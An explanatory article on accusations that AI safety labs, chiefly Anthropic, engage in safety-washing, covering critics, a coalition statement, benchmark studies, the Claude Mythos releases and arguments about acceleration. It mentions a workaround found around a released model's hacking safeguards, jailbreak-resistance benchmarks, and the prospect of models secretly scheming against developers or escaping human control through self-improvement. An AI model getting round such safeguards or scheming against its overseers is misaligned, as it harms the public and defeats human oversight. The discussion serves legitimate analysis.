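# Are AI safety labs safety-washing? The arguments against Anthropic, Conjecture and similar companies, and the replies

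## What a safety lab is, and who criticises it

A safety lab is a company or institute that builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason it exists. Most large AI companies employ people who work on safety, but a safety lab also claims that its existence makes the world safer. Some safety labs only study systems that others have made. A few build and sell their own, and these attract most of the criticism because their work also makes AI more powerful. The best known is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Its critics accuse it of safety-washing, which means presenting work, products or policies as making AI safer when they do not, or do so far less than claimed.

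Three other terms recur in the dispute. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, as opposed to how safely it does it. For example, training a model to write better software increases its capabilities, whereas training it to reliably refuse to help with a cyberattack makes it safer. A single piece of research can improve both, which is one reason people argue over what counts as safety work. The *frontier* is the level of the most capable models at a given time. A *theory of change* is an organisation's account of how its actions will lead to the good result it wants.

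*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) defines *recursive self-improvement* as AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. The worry is that each generation would build the next one faster, until people could no longer follow or correct what was happening. The term covers a wide range, from AI writing code while human researchers decide what to try, to AI systems designing and training their successors with nobody directing them. Critics and companies often use the term for different points on that range.

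### Anthropic's case for itself

Dario Amodei, formerly vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI with them. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. According to a Washington Times profile taken from Wikipedia, Anthropic's stated aim is to study the safety properties of AI systems "at the technological frontier" and use that research to release safe, reliable models.

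*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, was Anthropic's fullest early explanation of why a company worried about AI would build more of it. Anthropic argued that AI systems had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, so very powerful systems might arrive within a decade, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody yet knew how to train such systems to behave well reliably, and competition might push companies to release them anyway. Anthropic also argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. A safety lab therefore needed frontier models, which cost a great deal of money.

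Anthropic conceded in the essay that this plan could backfire by speeding up the technology it was meant to make safe. To limit that risk, the company exercised some restraint. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, and in 2022 it had kept an early version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It also acknowledged that the safety problem might be unsolvable, in which case it saw its job as gathering the evidence and raising the alarm.

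The theory of change also has a political part. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes it as the idea that leading on AI gives a company access to policymakers in Washington, which it can use to argue for policies adequate to address catastrophic risks. Both the scientific and the political argument require Anthropic to stay at or near the front of AI development. If safety research could be done on weaker models, or if access to policymakers did not produce better laws, Anthropic would lose much of its justification for competing.

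Connor Leahy and others founded Conjecture, a far smaller safety lab, in London in 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Conjecture also took investors' money and developed products while its founders warned of catastrophe, so many of the same questions apply to it.

### Three groups of critics

The people who attack safety labs want different things, and a concession that satisfies some of them would make matters worse for others.

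Critics who fear catastrophe largely accept Anthropic's description of the danger but object to what the company does about it. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes this case in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than humans. Leaders of AI companies, he writes, admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and justify building them by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares does not claim to know whether that reasoning is wrong, but he argues that anyone who acts on it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make the work necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of that duty. As part of his evidence, he cites a September 2026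 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high".

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, was blunter in the same year, putting his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. His statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

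Critics concerned with present harms think this debate focuses on the wrong risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that since its first version, Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from the technology already in use, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf thinks Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it is now dropping. By this argument, a lab could keep all its promises about catastrophic risk and still be safety-washing, because it chose which risks to count.

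Open-source advocates and accelerationists criticise the labs from the opposite side. Open-source advocates want AI models that anyone can download, run and modify. Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. Many in both camps suspect that warnings of catastrophe serve to keep the technology in a few hands. A dispute in June 2026 illustrates their concern. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that silently weakened its help to people developing their own frontier language models. One critic argued on X that recursive self-improvement would slow more if the lab with the top model agreed not to use it for frontier work and everyone else had access to it. Anthropic then gave up the secrecy, Fortune (2026) reported, and promised to show users every time the system passed a flagged request to an older model. It kept the restriction, partly because its terms of service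 limit the use of its models to build competing ones.

That episode also shows how much the critics disagree. Someone who fears uncontrolled self-improvement may welcome limits on who can use a frontier model to build the next one, while an open-source advocate sees those limits as the abuse. In December 2026, some social media users claimed that Amodei favours strict regulation to hold down open-source models that threaten Anthropic's business, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*.

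### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, people from all these camps published a joint three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic is hurrying to be the first company with AI that improves itself, even though its own warnings say such systems "could concentrate power and escape human control". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

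In its announcement the same day, the Future of Life Institute said the signatories were calling to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase is in the text on the statement's own site.

Constantin names the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the organiser. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre says it merely joined a coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's site belong to the centre. According to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

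The list of signatories is unusually mixed. It includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Soares and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause in AI development signed, as did Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence. Leahy, who now works for the campaign group ControlAI, is listed as co-founder and former chief executive of Conjecture. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on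 almost everything" but all see the danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The wording makes such a coalition possible. Someone who fears extinction can sign because of the phrase about escaping human control, and an accelerationist can sign because of the phrase about concentrated power. The signatories ask for no particular law, pause or technical standard, and would have struggled to agree on one. Some also run AI companies. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now heads River AI. The length and variety of the list are therefore weak evidence that the accusations are true. They may still be true, so each needs checking separately.

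The Center for AI Safety made three of the criticisms of Anthropic, as Constantin reports. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models are, by dropping commitments to pause unilaterally. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

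The Future of Life Institute details the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. In 2023 Anthropic said publicly that using advanced AI in AI research could make the risks worse, and in the same year a leaked presentation to investors described a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all". Yet in the filing for its share offering, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 90% of its own code, and warned that Anthropic might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute also cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement has nearly doubled the pace of AI development. Stan (2026) had drawn a similar contrast in June in *Anthropic's AI safety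 paradox*, noting that within six months Anthropic had published a 19,000-word warning about AI, weakened its safety pledge, called for an industry-wide slowdown and filed to go public.

These facts are awkward for Anthropic, but they do not alone prove bad faith. Writing code is only part of AI research, so the 90% figure does not show how much of the work humans still direct. A company can also warn of a technology and build it without contradicting itself, if it believes that less careful rivals will otherwise build it first. That belief is the core of Anthropic's defence. Whether it is true depends on what those rivals would have done without Anthropic, which the three-sentence statement does not address.

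Anthropic has replied to similar accusations in other exchanges. In October 2025, after Trump administration officials attacked the company, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed honest talk about risks and benefits among its principles. Before the share offering, a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*), and the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Citing that policy does little to answer critics who say Anthropic has just weakened it.

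Amodei himself responded to the lobbying charge in December 2026. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI had written that Anthropic's leaders talk sensibly about legislation but must now be judged by their actions. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei replied that he had worked behind the scenes for state AI laws for years, and he took responsibility for mistakes in a draft federal bill that had leaked in October.

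The share offering went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors were evidently not put off, though they were pricing Anthropic's expected profit.

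The accusations in the statement, and those made by the separate groups of critics, rest on three arguments. The argument from acceleration is that safety labs speed up the arrival of dangerous AI by more than their safety research can make up for. The argument from self-serving rules and norms is that the labs use their reputation for caution to shape laws and ideas of responsible conduct to suit their business. The argument from missing accountability is that nobody outside the labs can make them keep their promises. Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy, and critics doubt that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and elect a majority of the company's board, would overrule management when it mattered.

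## What counts as safety-washing

The term *safety-washing* comes from *greenwashing*, the practice of misleading people into thinking a company or its products are better for the environment than they are. The usual example is a hotel notice asking guests to reuse their towels to save the environment, which also lowers the hotel's laundry bill. Jay Westerveld, who coined *greenwashing*, concluded that the real objective was often profit. Animal welfare advocates accuse meat and egg producers of *humanewashing* when the packaging shows a rustic farm but the animals lived in an industrial one. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay for people worried about AI, draws on both cases and also mentions *AI ethics-washing*, in which a company pays lip service to ethical principles while ignoring or even undercutting them.

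Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" for AI in *Safetywashing*, a July 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had often used the word in 2018. Scholl reasoned that AI alignment was attracting more money and attention each year, so more people would have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped alignment. His example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he had not spoken to anyone who worked there.

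Scholl also noticed that greenwashing often does some good. The towel notices probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up surely care about the environment. So the definition of safety-washing has to cover exaggeration as well as pretence. Work that makes AI slightly safer still counts as safety-washing if a company greatly exaggerates how much it helps.

*Beware safety-washing* describes several ways a company might safety-wash. It can pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or hire a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it little power. The essay's main concern is that a company has less reason to spend money on being safe if it can win public approval by looking safe. People may also work for the company or fund it because they have misunderstood what it does.

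### How it differs from similar accusations

Safety research often fails, and failure alone is not safety-washing. A researcher who reports that a method might help and turns out to be wrong has made an honest error if the claim matched the evidence at the time. The accusation starts to fit when the claim goes well beyond the evidence, or when people keep repeating it after others have refuted it.

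Openly withdrawing a safety promise is not in itself safety-washing, because it doesn't misdescribe anything. When Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, critics could fairly say that it had gone back on its word. It would be safety-washing if a company then advertised the weaker policy as equally protective.

Safety-washing exaggerates how much something reduces risk, whereas hype exaggerates what a product can do. The two can overlap in AI, because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. Safety-washing also differs from regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. A company could do that while describing its safety work accurately, or mislead its customers without lobbying anyone.

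### Whether safety-washing requires intent

LessWrong users argued at length about intent after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic recommended the company's fellowship programme, which trains people in safety research. A commenter objected that two papers from the previous round were not mainly about safety. One described a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which, according to its abstract, could improve the training of frontier models. The fellows had used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether the method made a model more truthful. The commenter thought this test mostly shows whether a model knows the right answer. The commenter called labelling such work as safety research a central example of safety-washing, but later added that the researchers had probably not done so on purpose.

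A defender of the programme replied that safety-washing requires intent, so accidental safety-washing makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. The defender also counted at least four of the six projects as real safety work. Another participant answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming. This participant argued that if a large tobacco company employed scientists to study "cigarette safety", everyone would be suspicious of their findings, and that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake.

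Someone who knew several of the papers' authors thought it unfair to compare them to tobacco scientists. Tobacco scientists did not usually come from a community that had worried about smoking for years, whereas the Anthropic researchers who supervised the papers had come from one that worried about AI. This person argued that it was simpler to suppose the researchers were wrong than that money had corrupted them, and that if Anthropic were deliberately passing off other work as safety research, some true believers would have resigned and said so.

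The critic replied that nobody had alleged a deliberate scheme, and that tobacco scientists had also trained as honest statisticians and had presumably found ways to think of their work as good. On this view, safety-washing happens when a company's incentives skew its researchers' reasoning, so that their mistakes tend to favour the company. Another commenter made a similar point in reply to Hubinger, who had asked in *evhub's shortform* what Anthropic should do differently. The commenter wrote that even people who sincerely try to work on what matters absorb influences from their workplace that are hard to notice.

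The critic's account fits the word better, because a false claim about safety misleads the public just as much when the speaker believes it, and the term "ethics-washing" already covers a range of motives. *Beware safety-washing* cites a Forbes article that sorts ethics-washers into the ignorant, those whose good intentions slipped, those who stretch the truth and those who brazenly lie. Intent still matters for deciding how much to blame someone. It also affects what to do about it, because exposure may stop a liar, but someone who has fooled themselves needs an outsider to check their work.

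However, a charge of unconscious bias is hard to test on a single case, because an honest mistake can also happen to suit an employer. Supporting the charge would require showing that a lab's errors favoured its business much more often than they hurt it. Nobody in the discussion showed this, and the participant who made the tobacco comparison had not examined the two papers.

### Measuring it with benchmarks

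A reader of *Beware safety-washing* pointed out in reply that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a lab is doing it wrong. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tries to address part of this problem. It examines *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, to see whether those sold as safety tests measure anything other than general ability. It defines safety-washing as misrepresenting better capabilities as better safety.

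Their method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most, written PC₁. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The capabilities score of model *i* is its row of the table multiplied by those weights, or (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, got 4.85, and a very small Qwen model got −7.56.
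3. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the results so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This number compares two rankings. It is 1 if the most capable models are also the safest in exactly the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high measures general ability about as well as an ordinary capabilities benchmark does. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

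| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
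| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities. A developer could raise its score on those by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The result for TruthfulQA also supports the commenter who had objected to its use in the fellows' paper. The negative figures are more worrying because they mean more capable models did worse, flattering users more and knowing more about weapons.

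Small scoring choices can greatly affect how closely a safety measure correlates with accuracy. Ren and colleagues scored calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two common ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. A company could report either and truthfully say it had measured calibration.

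None of this shows that a particular company has safety-washed. A benchmark can track capabilities and still measure something people want, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect even if the improvement comes from general capability. A company misleads people only if it presents the score as the result of safety work. In one example from Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results as a safety measure on questions that the makers of BBQ, a bias benchmark, had included only to check reading comprehension. Scores on those questions had a 0.77 correlation with capabilities. The researchers added that people can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not", so their method does not settle the dispute about intent either. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later backed the MisAnthropic Statement, but they published their code, so others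 can check the figures.

Later research found that the problem goes beyond capabilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A good result on one safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on another. The rankings may differ because words such as "bias" cover several distinct properties.

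Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied similar checks to tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Headline scores correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. That correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. Such a large drop is a reason to be cautious about Ren and colleagues' exact numbers too, since they also come from a few dozen models at most.

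In the same study, a small Llama model was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the worst at recognizing harmless records as harmless on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. However, models from different developers differed in safety even when they had similar general knowledge. The study included only a few models from each developer, so this is weak evidence that what a developer does can affect safety apart from how capable its models are.

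### The Claude Mythos releases

Benchmarks cannot show whether a lab is presenting a business decision as a safety measure. The most disputed example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. It said the model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public.

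Cynics saw the April announcement as marketing, because a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell also tells customers how good the product is. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathised with those who describe Anthropic's announcements as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and asked why the company had released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

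If the cynics are right about the model, the restricted release was safety-washing, because Anthropic would have taken credit for containing a danger that hardly existed. The most thorough check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it, and Epoch AI treated these as separate skills.

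To measure exploit ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some testers had found the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field that was already advancing quickly.

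The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free usage through Project Glasswing, and Epoch AI noted that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In the widely used and heavily checked software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned about the model in a video, was less sure and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

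On this evidence, the April release does not fit the definition. Anthropic may have overstated how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, but the jump in its ability to write exploits was real, and that was a good reason to give defenders access first. The announcement was probably also good marketing, but a commercial benefit does not make a precaution safety-washing.

The June release is a harder case because it depends on how well the safeguards worked. Shortly afterwards, the US government learned of a way around them and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models temporarily for all customers. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and that such narrow workarounds were inevitable. If that account is right, the safeguards still did most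 of what Anthropic claimed. But if someone had found a general way to unlock the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic would have sold the public what it had warned about while calling it safe.

### Whether sincerity makes it worse

Thompson accepted that the cautious release might have been justified. His main argument is about what happens when a company sincerely believes in its safety mission, so it does not depend on anyone lying.

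Thompson starts with Anthropic's commercial position. Free models soon match much of what a frontier model can do, so a lab that only sells access to its model may never recover its costs. It does better if customers work in its own products, because they are less likely to leave and they generate data that can improve the next model. Thompson argues that Anthropic presents steps in this direction as safety measures. With Fable 5, for example, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even though it had promised some businesses that it would keep none. It said it needed the data to stop people from getting around its safeguards. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but Stratechery points out that the company did nothing to bind itself to that promise, such as storing the data with a third party.

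Thompson thinks these explanations persuade people because Anthropic's staff believe them. They see themselves as the only ones who take superintelligence seriously enough, and that belief "excuses decision after decision". Researchers get to feel responsible and the company makes money, so nobody inside has much reason to object. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which has always described its self-serving decisions as good for users. He concedes that they often were, but thinks the same confidence is much more dangerous in a company trying to build superintelligence.

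The best reply is that a policy can be good for both safety and business, as Thompson's own comparison suggests. Keeping data for a month could help a company spot misuse. Anthropic has also taken positions that look bad for its business, such as insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons in its dispute with the US Department of War. Thompson takes that dispute as a sign that Anthropic wants the final say over AI. But if he reads profitable decisions as self-interest and unprofitable ones as a desire for power, no decision could count against his theory.

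His point about the data is stronger because it is specific. Handing the data to a third party would have let Anthropic investigate misuse while making it harder to train on the data later. Its failure to do so does not prove bad faith, but details like this can distinguish a safety measure from a business decision that looks like one.

Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team. evhub explained that one of the team's tasks was to identify places where the company might be making a mistake about safety, and invited outsiders to suggest some. One of them doubted that the team would challenge the beliefs on which Anthropic's strategy depends. This commenter wrote that the company acted as though its models were quite unlikely to be secretly scheming against their developers, and that strong evidence to the contrary might force it to change course. If Thompson is right, those beliefs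 most need testing, and Anthropic's own staff are least likely to doubt them.

### Which harms count as safety

Heidy Khlaaf objects to Anthropic's focus on future catastrophes because the word "safety" covers more than that. Customers who hear "safe" might assume that the chatbot makes few dangerous errors and is of little use to fraudsters. The company would then have a reputation for safety in areas where it had done much less to earn it. Khlaaf also suspects commercial motives. She described one Anthropic announcement as a strategic signal that the company was "open for business", in comments published by the AI Now Institute.

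People who fear catastrophe make the opposite accusation. One example in *Beware safety-washing* is a company that talks about safety when it really means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. Each side thinks a lab can safety-wash by working on the other side's problem.

Hubinger gave the best reply to Khlaaf's kind of argument, though he was defending Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, not answering her. The partnership let US government agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis. Hubinger worried about "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which people expect a lab to prevent many other things besides catastrophes. The phrase adapts the journalist Ezra Klein's criticism of liberals who attach too many goals to every project. A lab with limited staff has to choose, and if the danger of catastrophe is as great as Anthropic says, it is reasonable to put preventing it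 first.

This answers the charge of neglect better than the charge of safety-washing. A lab that says it works on catastrophic risk, and makes no special claim about ordinary errors or fraud, misleads nobody. But Anthropic does not always limit its claims this way. Before the share offering it boasted of strong safeguards, and an ordinary customer would have taken that to include the chatbot's everyday behaviour.

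Khlaaf's critique also applies well beyond Anthropic. Desai and colleagues found that the developers of many recent commercial models reported results from only one bias benchmark, the accuracy score on BBQ, which correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A developer that reports only that score tells the public very little about whether its model treats people fairly.

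## Whether safety labs speed up dangerous AI

The argument from acceleration has three premises:

1. The lab advances AI capabilities.
2. Without the lab, those advances would have come later or not at all.
3. Faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. For example, a lab has sped up progress very little if its rivals would have made the same advance in the same week. A lab's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is hard to measure because we can only observe what happened. A lab that does bring dangerous AI closer might still lower the overall risk if its safety work does enough good.

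### What Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI

Remmelt Ellen set out a detailed version of the argument in September 2025, in a history of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He thinks they acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. He says he was writing a countercase, not a balanced analysis. Much of his evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI was developing *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. The team first used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on a model that could discuss human values, and his colleague Alec Radford had just built a small language model, GPT-1. Together they built GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3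 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to deliver, when doctoral students at leading American universities considered ten a luxury. Some of his colleagues argued for moving more gradually.

In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thinks publishing it was reckless because it drew competitors' attention to the benefits of scaling.

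By Hao's account, Amodei believed that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that its lead would give researchers time to make them safe. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled him. Ellen notes that Connor Leahy, an outsider who later co-founded Conjecture, could also use published descriptions of the methods to train his own version.

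This is good evidence that Anthropic's founders advanced capabilities before they started the company. Ellen acknowledges that they did not do it alone. Radford built the first model, and Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

Amodei's team expected that another company would soon scale up language models if OpenAI did not. Hao's reporting casts doubt on this for 2019 and 2020. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT models, but its leaders turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model. Meta's leaders were not interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

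OpenAI might have struggled without GPT-2. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, and a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 changed his mind. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

However, the same reporting suggests that GPT-3 did not start the race by itself. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies committed fully only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, by which time Amodei's group had left. Ellen can answer that ChatGPT relied on the group's models and on RLHF. We can only guess how long OpenAI would have taken without them, but "a few years" is at least plausible, since no other company was then attempting anything similar.

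It doesn't follow that Anthropic as a company has had an effect that large. Ellen's examples from its early years are much weaker. In July 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once (about 75,000 words), roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which became popular with programmers, and that October it was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art. Whether these releases broke an assurance not to push the frontier is a separate dispute. By 2026 Anthropic also had several rich competitors, so the reply that someone else would have done the same work is much more convincing now than in 2019.

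Ellen also answers that people worried about safety helped create those competitors. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety work, was an early investor in DeepMind. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted Altman. Each time, the founders recruited engineers and raised money by talking about safety, and the company then became dependent on large investors. If this is right, each new lab could point to rivals that would build the technology anyway, but those rivals existed partly because earlier founders had reasoned the same way.

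The excuse also has a logical weakness when several companies use it at once. Suppose two labs are a week apart and everyone else is six months behind. Closing either lab would delay the next advance by a week at most, but closing both would delay it by about six months. Each can truthfully say that it makes almost no difference, although together they have sped up AI by half a year. Continuing can still be rational for each lab, because neither can close the other, but an agreement between them could achieve far more than either could by stopping alone.

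A new lab might also slow its rivals slightly by hiring their researchers and buying chips they wanted. Ellen thinks the effect of buying chips is temporary, because higher demand leads manufacturers to produce more.

### How safety research feeds capabilities

Ellen had argued earlier, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), that even safety researchers do harm by working at these companies. His main reason is that techniques for inspecting models and controlling their behavior also help engineers turn them into products. He adds that researchers who study dangerous capabilities inside a lab may give colleagues ideas for building them, and that a visible safety effort helps the company recruit idealistic people and win over politicians.

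RLHF is the clearest example of safety research that also makes AI more useful. Its inventors showed in 2017 that people could train a system to do complex tasks by giving feedback on less than 1% of what it did. A language model that has only learned to predict text often ignores instructions, and RLHF makes it follow them. This improves safety because a model that ignores instructions is hard to control, but it is also what customers pay for. Ren and colleagues found the same overlap in safety benchmarks, about half of which rewarded general ability.

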